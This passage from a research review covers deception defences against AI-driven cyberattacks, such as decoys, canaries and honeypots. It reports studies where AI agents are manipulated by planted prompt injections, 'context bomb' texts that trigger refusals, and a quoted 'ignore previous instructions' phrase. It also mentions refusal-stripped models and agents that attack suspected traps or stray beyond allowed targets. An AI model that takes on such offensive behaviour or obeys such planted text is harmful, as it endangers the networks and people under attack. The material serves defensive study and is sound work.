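In their clearest result, human participants who had just defended a point successfully chose it again in 36% of cases with forecasts and 27% without, compared with the 17% expected from random choice. After a failure, they repeated their choice in only 13% and 8% of cases. The automated defenders did not show this pattern. Aref and colleagues consider it consistent with prospect theory, but a habit of staying after a win and moving after a loss would explain it equally well. Either way, an attacker who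 noticed the pattern could immediately return to a point it had just taken, knowing that the defender would probably be elsewhere.

Such weaknesses might be a reason to pair people with AI defenders. Aref and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yinuo Du and others that evaluated cognitive agents as teammates for human cyber defenders. But a large, broader review that they also cite found that, on average, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone, and that the problem was mainly in decision tasks. A test of a mixed defence team therefore needs to compare the team with both the person alone and the program alone.

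### Choosing a training opponent

Each kind of opponent teaches a defender something different, and each leaves its own signs when the defender has adapted to it too closely.

| Training opponent | Why use it | Signs of over-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Fast, and easy for others to repeat | Losses rise after a small change to the script, and decoys always appear in the same places |
| Optimal | Prepares the defender for a rational attacker | The policy works in theory but protects much less against people |
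| Self-play | Improves as the defender improves | A new attacker trained against the frozen defender easily beats it |
| Cognitive | Learns and makes mistakes as people do | Results depend on the model's memory settings, or collapse when the attacker lacks the assumed bias |
| Language model | Resembles the AI agents that now carry out intrusions | Results drop when the tester changes the model or its instructions |
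| Mixed population | Exposes the defender to several styles of attack | A good average hides one type of attacker that usually wins |

The peSSE warnings in the Insider Attack Game, most of which people ignored, are an example of over-fitting to an optimal attacker.

Language models are the least developed option. *When AI Meets AI* (Li, 2026), a doctoral-style research proposal, describes a game between an AI attacker and an AI defender, both possibly based on language models, in which a human expert makes the final decision on where decoys go. The experiments are still to come. Computing time will be an obstacle in any such project, because a scripted attacker picks its next move almost instantly, while a language model must generate text for every move in what may be millions of games. A practical compromise would be to train mostly against faster opponents and keep language models for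 the final stages and for testing.

A mixed population of attackers is the safest default when the defender doesn't know who will attack. The attackers should be built in different ways, since ten variants of Meander would have the same blind spots. Shashkov's *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* provides a model for the testing stage, in which attackers and defenders trained by different algorithms compete against one another.

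The designer should also keep at least one type of attacker out of training and save it for testing. If the defender trains on scripts and self-play, for instance, the test can use an IBL attacker, and the next round of training can leave out a different type. The defender's worst result matters more than its average, because an intruder needs only one approach that works.

### The missing test against skilled people

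None of these studies tested a trained defender against skilled human attackers. The CAGE defenders played against scripts, the self-play defender played against other programs, and Shinde's biased attackers were simulated. The human participants in these studies were online workers acting as defenders. The closest test is the experiment by Gutierrez and colleagues in which people attacked a network while an algorithm moved the decoys, but that algorithm learned during play and had not trained against a model of its opponents.

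Nobody yet knows whether training against a cognitive model produces a better defender against real intruders than training against the scripted attacker Meander. To test this, three groups of red teamers could attack the same network on a cyber range. One group would face a defender trained against cognitive attackers, another a defender trained against scripted ones, and the third a simple rule with the same number of decoys. If the two trained defenders did equally well, the cognitive model would have added nothing, even if both beat the rule.

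Such a test would also expose the defenders to moves that the simulator does not contain. In CAGE-2, an attacker can only scan, exploit, gain privileges or disrupt. A red teamer who keeps running into decoys might stop scanning and read an employee's email to learn which servers people really use, which the defenders would not have faced in training.

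## Repeating the human experiments with AI attackers

Researchers who can't recruit enough red teamers can still run a language model against the same network hundreds of times. In 2026, two companies repeated earlier human experiments with language models in place of the people. Horizon3.ai used the Honeyquest task, and Tracebit ran its own version of the Tularosa study.

Both companies sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in the results. Tracebit sells canaries and wrote that "offensive AI agents represent an existential threat to a company like Tracebit". The models in both studies are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the percentages may already be out of date.

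### Language models on the Honeyquest task

*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) is Horizon3.ai's summary of the experiment, which the three researchers published as *Honeyquest for LLMs*. They showed 21 models from ten providers the same 174 snapshots that Kahlhofer and colleagues had prepared for people. The models marked likely targets and likely traps, as people had in the human study, and gave 10,962 answers, or three per model for each snapshot.

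| Type of snapshot | Models took the bait | People took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Web server responses | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

Every model fell for the decoys more often than the average person did. Rates ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models. Obvious fakes worked especially well, and models attacked conspicuous passwords and keys 83 to 100% of the time.

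Prinos and colleagues conclude that more capable models are no better at resisting bait, but their results differ between model families. Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait in 92% of cases, Opus 4.7 in 77% and Opus 4.8 in 73%. The rate also fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5, but it rose from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for the later Kimi K2.5. If the decline in the Claude and GPT families has continued, the best current models may take the bait less often than the average of 78.5%.

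The models also found the real weakness in 77.6% of the snapshots that had one, compared with 44% for people. This doesn't necessarily show greater skill, because anyone who marks more lines will hit more weaknesses and more decoys. People marked real weaknesses somewhat more often than decoys (44% compared with 37%), while models marked both about equally often. This comparison is rough because many snapshots contained only a weakness or only a decoy, but it gives no sign that models were better at telling the two apart. A better test is how often each group attacks something in a harmless snapshot, which people did 44% of the time.

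In the human study, adding a decoy to a snapshot made people 22% less likely to mark the real weakness. Prinos and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of this kind in models. No agent worked in parallel in this test, although they explain the result by saying that an agent working in parallel takes both the bait and the real target. A simpler explanation is that a model can mark several lines in one answer without penalty, while people answered in a median of 19 seconds and may have stopped looking after their first find. Allowing only one attack per snapshot would force the model to choose.

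### Is it a mistake to attack a suspected trap?

The white paper claims that models recognise traps and attack anyway. When a model expressed suspicion of a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked one 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it 20% of the time. Models that mentioned traps more often were no better at avoiding them (r = 0.08, p = 0.73). But with only 21 models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.43 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

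The published examples suggest that the 73.4% mixes several kinds of behaviour. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys, then attacked another line without recognising that it was also a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that nothing in a snapshot looked like deliberate bait and then attacked a decoy, which is an ordinary mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that an absurdly old server version was possibly a honeypot but "worth probing". In the clearest contradiction, an answer called a file an obvious honeypot and marked it for attack anyway.

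Mentions of traps are also a weak measure of recognition when the task is to find traps. Prinos and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning. People often suspected traps in harmless snapshots, and the 98% is impressive only if the model seldom did the same.

Opus 4.7's decision to probe was reasonable, because the task had no penalty for being wrong. Suppose an attacker thinks a file is 80% likely to be fake. A real file is worth 10 points and touching a fake one costs c points, so the average gain from trying it is

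0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × c

This is positive whenever c is below 2.5. In Honeyquest c was zero, so an attacker who wanted to find as many weaknesses as possible should have tried the file even if it was 99% likely to be fake. The answer that called a file an obvious honeypot is harder to justify, because the task had a separate mark for traps.

People faced no penalty either, yet they took the bait half as often. The difference in behaviour is therefore real, but it may reflect how each group understood the task. Professionals used to avoiding alarms at work might bring that habit to a questionnaire, while a model might interpret "worth attacking" literally. Prinos and colleagues could test this by telling the models that touching a decoy ends the attack. If the models then took the bait far less often, the original result would mostly reflect the missing penalty.

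Honeyquest also covers only a small part of an intrusion. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model received one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The researchers chose this design to separate the model's judgement from the software that lets it act, and they call for a follow-up with full agents. The test therefore doesn't show what a model would do after trying a fake password and seeing it fail.

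### The Tularosa study in a cloud account

Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* presents the results of 951 attacks by ten models, running as full agents, on an account in AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a follow-up from July, describes the company's test range in more detail. The test account contained about 300 resources, such as storage, databases and virtual machines, with names that suggested a company's live systems. Tracebit had deliberately misconfigured some of them to open ten attack paths. Each agent started with the access keys of a user with few privileges. Tracebit prompted it to act as a red teamer, explore everything, be stealthy where possible and achieve as much as it could without destroying anything.

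In the 951-run study, the agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs that led to a compromise, canaries raised an alert before the first critical action, with a median lead of eight minutes. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, specifies that the percentage covers only these runs, though some of Tracebit's summaries apply it to all 951. It must also exclude runs without canaries in the account.

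This is close to the Tularosa result, in which every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful exploit. But half of the machines in that study were decoys. In Tracebit's July follow-up, the account held a single decoy, and no agent completed an attack path without setting it off. Few agents completed one at all, because the decoy also contained text meant to make them stop. A person who picks a few machines to attack could easily miss one decoy among 300 resources. An agent that lists and reads every stored password will find the fake one however many real ones surround it, so for such an attacker the placement of decoys matters more than their number.

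The alert gives a median lead of eight minutes, so an analyst who takes longer than that to respond will be too late about half the time. In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) calls this an uncomfortably short time to notice, understand and contain an attack.

Tracebit also chose the attack paths, designed the decoys and gave the agents their foothold, so the study doesn't show how agents would fare in a network somebody else built. By July, Tracebit still couldn't test Anthropic's Fable models, because their safeguards blocked the attacks, and was looking for a reliable way to assess OpenAI's models.

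A November experiment partly filled this gap. In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, Tracebit ran a modified version of the attack tool ARTEX with six models, most of them newer than those in its earlier tests. All 59 runs touched a canary. The median time to the first touch was between one and a half and just over four minutes for five models, and almost 13 minutes for the sixth, GPT-6 Astra. The account also contained nine other traps designed for AI attackers, which may have led some agents to canaries they would otherwise have missed.

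### The effect of a warning on AI attackers

Like the Tularosa researchers, Tracebit told some of its attackers that deception might be present. Full compromise, meaning administrator rights and a lasting foothold, fell from 20% of runs to 3%, according to Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026). Even with only 100 runs per group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 experiments.

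Tracebit's explanation is that an agent that suspects bait has to slow down and second-guess everything it finds. The Tularosa researchers gave a similar explanation for people, but in their study the warning had no statistically significant effect when no decoys were present.

According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues see a conflict with their own results. Tracebit's agents became less successful when they expected traps, while Honeyquest's models expected traps and attacked them anyway. The researchers suggest that the environment, the prompt or the type of decoy could explain the difference.

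The choice of models cannot explain all of the difference between the two studies, because Claude Opus 4.7 took part in both. According to hrbrmstr, the warning greatly reduced the model's success in Tracebit's test, but in Honeyquest it took the bait 77% of the time.

Differences in how the two studies were designed and what they measured explain much of the conflict. Honeyquest asked every model to look for traps, so it had no unwarned group, and its models might have taken the bait even more often without that request. It also counted how often models took bait, while Tracebit's result concerns how often agents took over the account. Warned people in the Tularosa study touched their first decoy sooner than unwarned people but still made less progress on several measures. Warned AI attackers could similarly keep touching decoys but complete fewer attacks.

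A long attack also magnifies small changes in behaviour. If a full compromise takes ten steps and an unwarned agent completes each one 85% of the time, it completes all ten in 0.85^10, or about 20%, of its attacks. If a warning lowers the rate to 70% per step, that falls to 0.70^10, or about 3%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that moderately more hesitation at each step would be enough to produce Tracebit's result. Honeyquest's models made only one judgement at a time, so the effect of hesitation could not accumulate.

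The instruction to be stealthy may also have contributed. It gives an agent a reason to avoid anything that might raise an alert, and a warning implies that almost anything might. Honeyquest's models had no such instruction. Tracebit could test this with four groups of agents, given the warning, the stealth instruction, both or neither. If the stealth instruction is the cause, the warning should have much less effect on agents without it.

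The agents may also have treated the warning as an instruction. A person who reads that there may be deception on the network can decide how much it matters, but a model that finds the same sentence in its prompt may treat it as a request from its operator to be careful, even if that means missing the objective. This matters because, as Cox points out, defenders do not write the attacker's prompt. They can only place a warning somewhere the agent will read it, such as a file or a login banner, and the agent may give that less weight.

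Text in the environment can influence agents. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for four models. But the fake report named particular resources, so it was much more specific than a general warning.

Telling an agent about deception can also backfire. Cordeiro and colleagues found that, with the same models and workflow, a prompt designed to counter deception raised their agents' success against honeypots from 19% to 97%. Their agents were given guidance on how to deal with deception, whereas Tracebit's were told only that it was possible. A defender's warning is therefore likely to work best on agents that cannot reliably check what is real.

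### Which assumptions about people carry over

The cognitive models in earlier sections assume that attackers forget, get tired, focus on one thing at a time, dislike losses and worry about exposure. The experiments on AI attackers provide much more evidence about some of these assumptions than others.

| Assumption about people | Evidence from AI attackers | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Memories fade with time | Indirect | Not in the same way |
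| Long work tires them | Measured as progress over long attacks | No |
| They attend to one thing at a time | Measured in Honeyquest, observed in agents | Mostly not |
| Losses weigh more than gains | Neither repeated experiment tested it | Unknown |
| They fear exposure | Indirect, from canary alerts and warnings | Weakly, unless something makes them suspicious |

A language model's short-term memory is its context, the text it has read and written in a session. A failed login from 50 steps ago is still there word for word, as long as the context has room for it, but its influence can weaken. In the July follow-up, Tracebit tested short texts meant to make a model refuse to continue. Texts that worked in a bare prompt mostly failed during an attack, when the agent's context already held tens of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) of other material.

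This kind of forgetting depends on how much text has accumulated, not elapsed time. If it also applies to losses, the best moment for a false warning would still be soon after a true one, but the defender would have to count tokens instead of turns. None of these studies tested this. An agent also normally starts a new session with an empty context, so it may fall for a decoy that caught it an hour earlier unless its software saves notes between sessions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposes defences that exploit memory limits like these and other weaknesses of language models.

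Tracebit's failed texts are also a reason for caution about Honeyquest, because the snapshot was most of what the model had to consider there. A decoy that stands out in Honeyquest may influence an agent much less when the agent has already taken many steps in an attack.

The assumption that attackers get tired is the one that most clearly fails for AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved the models' progress by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. A decoy designed to exhaust an intruder's patience is therefore likely to have little effect of that kind on an agent. It can still use up the agent's time and its operator's money, but the operator sets the limits on both.

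Honeyquest found no reliable sign that decoys distract models from real targets. Attack tools such as ARTEX make distraction even harder because they run several agents at once. A decoy may occupy one agent for an hour while another continues towards the payroll server. The defender can expect the first agent to trigger an alert, but should assume that the attack on the real server is continuing.

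Neither repeated experiment tested loss aversion, since the models had nothing of their own to lose. Compromises dropped after Tracebit's warning, but ordinary caution would produce that drop even without loss aversion. A proper test would give agents the same choice in two forms. In one, the agent already controls a machine and risks losing it by trying for a better one. In the other, it starts without the machine and chooses between taking it safely and gambling on the better one, with the same final outcomes and odds. An agent without loss aversion should choose the same way in both. The test should look like an ordinary step in an attack, because the models' training data probably includes many textbook versions of the problem, and they may reproduce the expected answer.

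Tracebit prompted its agents to be stealthy, but in nearly all the compromises they set off a canary first. Real intruders' agents can be just as hasty. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes an attack on one of Amazon's live honeypots, a fake server offering tools for AI models. Amazon concluded that the attacker was an AI agent. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, the agent chose the tool that returned cloud credentials, and within ten seconds it had tried the fake credentials.

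This haste may make sense for the attacker. A person who triggers an alarm may lose weeks of work or go to prison. An agent loses nothing when a run ends, and its operator can cheaply start another if the foothold survives or there is a spare one. But the operator has something to lose, and can prompt the agent to be more cautious. In the ARTEX runs, GPT-6 Astra first touched a canary late, which might mean that this newer model is more cautious, but it might also mean that Astra worked more slowly or explored in a different order.

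Some defenders hope to create this caution themselves. Tracebit quotes OpenAI as saying at the Black Hat security conference that defenders should use honeytokens, because an agent works more slowly when it has to consider whether a password will trigger an alert. The warning result supports this, but the warning was a sentence in the prompt. An experiment that relied on decoys alone to create suspicion would test OpenAI's advice better.

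### People who attack with AI help

Many attackers will be people working with AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 85% said they would keep a person involved even if AI could do the whole job.

Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 40 testers, whom they paired mainly by experience. They randomly gave one member of each pair an AI assistant, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model belongs to the cheap family that the FBI found in most attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network with only one section reachable from outside. Experts checked the reported findings against evidence of what participants had done, so invented results did not count.

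People with the assistant made more valid findings and reached more machines than people without it, and more of them got into the internal network, but the highest individual score came from someone working without AI. When the researchers ran the assistant alone for the same length of time, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. That contrasts with Tracebit's agents, but those agents started inside the account with working keys. The test of the assistant alone was also a single run with one model, so it is weak evidence that agents need human help in general.

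Yu and colleagues planted no decoys, but two of their results are useful to defenders who do. First, participants with the same assistant tended to follow similar attack paths. A defender could run a few popular models against a copy of the company's network and put decoys where their paths overlap, which might catch many different attackers. Second, assisted participants took many more actions against machines that their instructions put off limits. If criminals' assistants also stray beyond their intended target, they have more chances to hit a decoy.

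But the person can also correct the AI. The researchers analysed 1,131 human interventions, in which people approved a proposed step, corrected an error or sent the assistant in a new direction. If the assistant remarks that a file looks like a honeypot, an experienced tester might tell it to stay away. That would prevent the problem Horizon3.ai found, in which an AI suspects a decoy but does not avoid it. However, an assistant that tries a password within seconds of finding it may set off the alert before anyone reads the remark. Adding canaries to the same experiment would show which happens more often, especially if the researchers recorded whether the person or the assistant first suspected each decoy and how long the assistant waited before using it.

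## Designing decoys for AI attackers

Designers of decoys for AI attackers need to know how language-model agents fail, because a decoy that relies on tiredness or fear of exposure is unlikely to work well against a program. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues catalogued many of these failures in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, and later researchers have built defences around several of them.

### Weaknesses to design for

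An agent acts on the text it reads and often can't check who wrote it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that an agent may stop looking for known flaws if it reads in a log entry that they have all been fixed. This worked even when the entry was in an odd place, such as the code of a web page.

Agents can also lose track of what matters long before their context is full. In one test, the attack agent PentestGPT had a to-do list with one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials. The researchers then added useless tasks. When the list reached about 60 tasks, or 10,000 tokens, the agent chose the valuable one only about 20% of the time, although the models could hold at least 128,000 tokens.

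The attacker's operator usually pays for each token, and an agent may reread its history at every step. Useless text therefore keeps slowing the agent and adding to the operator's bill after the agent has moved on. When researchers lured PentestGPT into listing more than 2,000 files, each later step took 60 times as long.

Agents tend to follow a promising lead to its end. The researchers gave PentestGPT a file server on which one folder, "private_docs", contained 250 more folders, nested one inside another and with similarly tempting names. The agent consistently reached the deepest folder in 20 trials.

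Finally, most commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a defender can plant a question about explosives in a login message and hope that the model refuses to continue.

Decoys that rely on exploration should last longest, because an agent that never opens an unfamiliar file or tries a password it has found will rarely break into anything. The other weaknesses are easier to remove or avoid, since developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions and attackers can choose one without safety training.

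### Planted instructions and safety refusals

The first defences aimed at AI attackers used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that a model will read. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system of decoy services with deliberate flaws. Mantis sends its instructions only after an agent has exploited one of these flaws. By then the agent has shown hostile intent, and it is easier to manipulate because its attack seems to be working.

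Another honeypot from late 2024 used planted instructions to make agents reveal themselves. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist such instructions. Their judgement is more credible because Pasquini and Reworr helped create the two honeypots. They also note that one mode of Mantis leads the agent to compromise the attacker's machine. This can count as hacking back, so many defenders could not use it.

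Models from 2024 already showed resistance. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added wording such as "ignore previous instructions" to their other tricks, most of the tricks worked less often because the models detected the manipulation.

In July 2026, Tracebit tested the opposite approach, using texts it called context bombs to make the attacking model refuse rather than obey. Each text raised a forbidden topic and was placed in a decoy password store. Across five models and 152 runs, the share of attacks that gained administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), dangerous biology stopped Western models, while stopping Chinese models required politically sensitive subjects, written in Chinese.

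Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* points out that planting text to trigger a refusal works only on models with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* compared a small Qwen model with versions altered to remove refusals. In 82 attacks, the original gained administrator rights in 20.5% of its runs and the altered versions in 2.3%. Removing refusals may have damaged other abilities, but one small model is little evidence about large ones. Tracebit also built a text that stopped both kinds of model without triggering a refusal, so some planted text can still work against models without guardrails.

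### Cloak, Honey, Trap

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues grouped 15 techniques into three families, and only one technique requires prompt injection.

- **Cloaks** hide or distort information. For example, the defender can add invisible characters to a version number, so that a person reads it normally but a model may not see it.
- **Honey** exposes AI attackers. A web address can have an invisible ending that a model reads and a person does not. If someone visits the address with the ending, the visitor is probably a language model.
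- **Traps** waste the agent's effort or stop it. In one, three files each say that the password is in the next. GPT-4o noticed that it was going in circles but kept checking, and after eight rounds it began to invent passwords.

The researchers wrote 249 deceptive texts and put each into 17 kinds of material that an attacker might read, such as web pages and configuration files. They tested three attack agents (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) with four models. The average success rate was 55% with GPT-4o, 62% with Llama 3.1, 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

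Most techniques counted as successful if another language model judged that the false information had entered the agent's notes. But an agent can write down a false lead and still break in by another route, so the test of complete attacks is more useful. In that test, PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked 11 practice machines three times without defences and three times with ten planted items on each machine, and it never got into a defended machine.

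The researchers call this a 100% success rate on 11 machines, but the agent had also failed to get into four of them without defences, so only the other seven are evidence that the defences worked. That is still a strong result against this agent, though the agent is now a weak attacker.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argued that the weaknesses come from the basic design of language models and would probably persist. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting 13 items, modelled on Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, around 15 web applications with known flaws. Four newer models attacked each application, giving 60 pairs of attacker and application. The attackers succeeded in 29 pairs without the items and in 29 with them.

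The models ignored six of the 13 items, which were irrelevant to what the agent was investigating. They dropped five more after one or two checks and worked around the last two. The comparison could have missed a modest benefit, because a pair counted as exploited if any of three attempts succeeded. Even so, scattering false clues around an application no longer looks like a way to keep a capable agent out.

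### Nine techniques against seven models

Tracebit's October 2026 study, the source of the fake security report, had much better results with traps that the defender prepares in advance. Many of these traps give the agent something to work on. For instance, an encrypted file can lead it to spend time cracking the password, and a slow recovery service keeps it waiting and retrying. Another technique, called grandstanding, encourages the agent to describe its access and intentions.

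The starting point was much the same as in Tracebit's earlier tests, but each agent had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Tracebit completed 773 runs, about ten for each combination of model and technique. The comparison group faced ordinary canaries, so the results measure what the new traps added to those canaries.

| Model | Reached an objective with canaries only | Reached an objective with all nine techniques added |
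|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Every run | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | Every run | 3 of 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | Every run | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All seven | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

The overall fall from 99% to 19% is an average over the models Tracebit chose. For an attacker who can use Astra, the relevant result is in the first row, where the drop is small enough to be chance. Tracebit says that more capable models have been harder to deceive.

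The traps did slow Astra down. Its average run grew from 9 minutes to 81, its model costs rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and it reached 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. After five minutes, none of the 70 runs with all nine techniques had reached an objective, compared with 41 of the 71 without them. That delay is valuable to a defender whose canaries have already raised an alert. The extra cost matters less, because an attacker who expects to steal a payroll database can easily afford $22.

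The fake report, which labels real targets as canaries, may account for much of the combined result. Against the four weakest models, it was almost as effective alone as all nine techniques together. But Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*. This may be because the report names real machines, so an agent that doubts the report can use it to find targets. A defender who plants such a report should therefore leave the most valuable systems out of it.

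Recognising a decoy does not always stop an AI attacker from spending time on it. In one run, GLM 5.3 recognised that a decoy service was effectively endless but went through 825 pages made of the same six fragments. With the encryption trap alone, GLM took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of 4, though it still reached one in all ten runs.

Tracebit excluded refusals, blocks by model providers and technical failures, so attacks that the model's safety training stopped don't count as successes for the traps. But if the traps caused some of the refusals, the exclusion would understate their effect, and if it removed different kinds of run from the two groups, they would no longer be fully comparable. Tracebit sells deception products and describes itself as "naturally biased". It also built the test environment, and *Inside the Tracebit Deception Factory* reports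 that agents there had spotted the fake cloud, found access left behind by earlier agents and completed attacks that the scoring software missed.

Because the effect varies so much between models, a defender would benefit from knowing which one is attacking. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys for this purpose. One offers passwords only to visitors who first write a short record explaining a change to the system, and the record's wording helps to identify the model. Their method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. It needs no planted instructions, but it works only if the agent writes the record to get the passwords. A defender could then choose a decoy to suit the model, such as a fake report for DeepSeek or a slow service for Astra.

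### Building the decoy during the attack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues think fixed clues fail because an agent that follows them finds nothing more. Their system, AgentSnare, creates a fake computer as the agent explores it. When the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one to suit what the agent seems to be looking for. An ordinary program records everything the agent has seen, so a file has the same contents when the agent reopens it and a password found in one place works in another.

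The small model learned to write such files from a simulated attacker, much as the AI defenders in earlier sections trained against simulated opponents.

1. The simulated attacker sends a command to the fake computer.
2. A larger model writes several possible responses.
3. The training software simulates what the attacker would do after each response.
4. It keeps the response that most often leads the attacker to continue exploring the decoy.

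Wang and colleagues trained the small model on 24,807 of these choices, then tested it on the same 60 pairs of attacker and application. Cowrie, a fake command line with prepared content, cut the number of exploited pairs from 29 to 19. HoneyLLMd, whose responses come from a general language model, cut it to 13, and AgentSnare cut it to zero. The agents spent half their actions inside the decoy, and 90% of their claims to have finished the job were based on fake evidence.

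The real application remained open to attack throughout. Each attempt ended after 200 actions, so AgentSnare may have used up the attackers' actions more than it removed their ability to break in. An operator with more money could allow 2,000 actions. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the attackers eventually return to the real target.

It is also unclear how much the simulated attacker contributed. One further model exploited three of 15 applications when the system defending them lacked the special training, and none when the system had it. With so few applications, that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit may come from keeping the fake computer consistent.

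*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) also responds to the agent's behaviour, but it tries to capture the attacker's API key, the code that lets the agent use its own language model. It gives a web application fake addresses that normal visitors have no reason to open. A language model responds to anyone who opens one, gives stronger hints of a flaw the longer they keep probing, and eventually asks for the key. A defender who captured the key could report it to the provider of the agent's model, which could close the account.

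The researchers tested eight attack agents, each with two models and three runs per model. Successful attacks on the real application fell from 46 of 48 runs to 38, and AgentTrap captured a key in 9 runs.

All nine keys came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which also account for six of the eight prevented attacks. The other six agents together succeeded in 35 of 36 runs without the defence and 33 of 36 with it. Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Strix was safe because it runs its attack tools in a sandbox that can't reach the key. An attacker can copy that precaution without needing a better model.

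AgentTrap did best against DeepSeek's cheap Flash model. When CAI and PentestAgent ran on Flash, AgentTrap reduced their successes from five in six runs to none. Criminals have used such models widely, so the defence might work against many current attackers, though stronger models already resist it.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap protect the real application only while the agent chooses the decoy instead. The Gingerbread House uses a router to send confirmed attackers to an isolated copy, so its protection doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

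Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places that an attacker is likely to target. A second model designs fake pages, addresses and passwords to suit the application. During an attack, the router follows fixed rules. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if they use a fake password, open a decoy or send an exploit to one of the predicted places.

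Roh and colleagues tested this on web applications with real, published flaws. ARTEX, the tool behind the ConnectWise compromise, ran on DeepSeek's Flash model.

| Attacker and applications | Real application compromised without defence | Compromised with the planned honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 |

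The first row is the least reliable as a forecast because the researchers developed the defence using that attacker and those applications. The last row is the most useful because none of its 20 applications influenced the design.

ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but against copies of the applications instead of the real ones. It exploited the copies of 14 of the original 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically confirmed it after five or six requests, within half a minute. In two of the 31 valid runs on the original applications, ARTEX sent attack code to the real application before the router confirmed it, but these attacks failed.

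Only 22 of the 39 plans for those applications included the vulnerable part among the predicted targets. When a plan missed it, ARTEX revealed itself by attacking another predicted target or touching a decoy. A more careful attacker, or one that already knew the flaw, might go straight to the vulnerable part and succeed on its first request.

ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and five of those reports correctly labelled another item as a decoy. The models in Honeyquest likewise suspected one trap and fell for another. Opus 4.8, however, never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs. The router still cut Opus 4.8's successful attacks from 26 to 5, so the defence can work even when the planted secrets don't deceive the model.

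The experiment did not include a router that simply blocks confirmed attackers, which might have protected the applications equally well with no copy to maintain. The copy likely has one advantage over blocking, because a diverted attacker may believe that the attack has worked, while a blocked one knows to return from a new address. Roh and colleagues did not test attackers that change address, and the router they used would treat each new address as a new visitor.

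They also tried adding a language model that created new decoys during the attack, along with stricter rules for the router. Opus 4.8's successes fell from five to one, which could be chance, and ARTEX already had none. For a defender with a small budget, the fixed plan is the better place to start, since it cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

### Costs, side effects and lasting value

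| Defence | What the defender needs | Risk to legitimate users and agents | Could better training defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak, Honey, Trap | A free tool and places to plant text | False records can mislead staff and the company's own AI tools | Yes, newer models ignored similar items |
| Refusal texts | A short text inside a decoy | The company's own AI assistant may also stop | The attacker can pick a model without refusals |
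| Tracebit's nine techniques | Fake documents and services, with no model running | A fake report can mislead the company's own security agents | Partly, as Astra's results suggest |
| AgentSnare | A small model on one graphics card | Low if visitors never follow the hidden hints | Partly, if agents learn to return to the real target |
| AgentTrap | A language model running during attacks | Low if nobody needs the fake addresses, but untested with real users | Yes, and a sandbox already protects the key |
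| Gingerbread House | Source code, a full copy and a reliable way to recognise visitors | A customer mistaken for an attacker stays on the copy | Less easily, since attack traffic can reveal the attacker |

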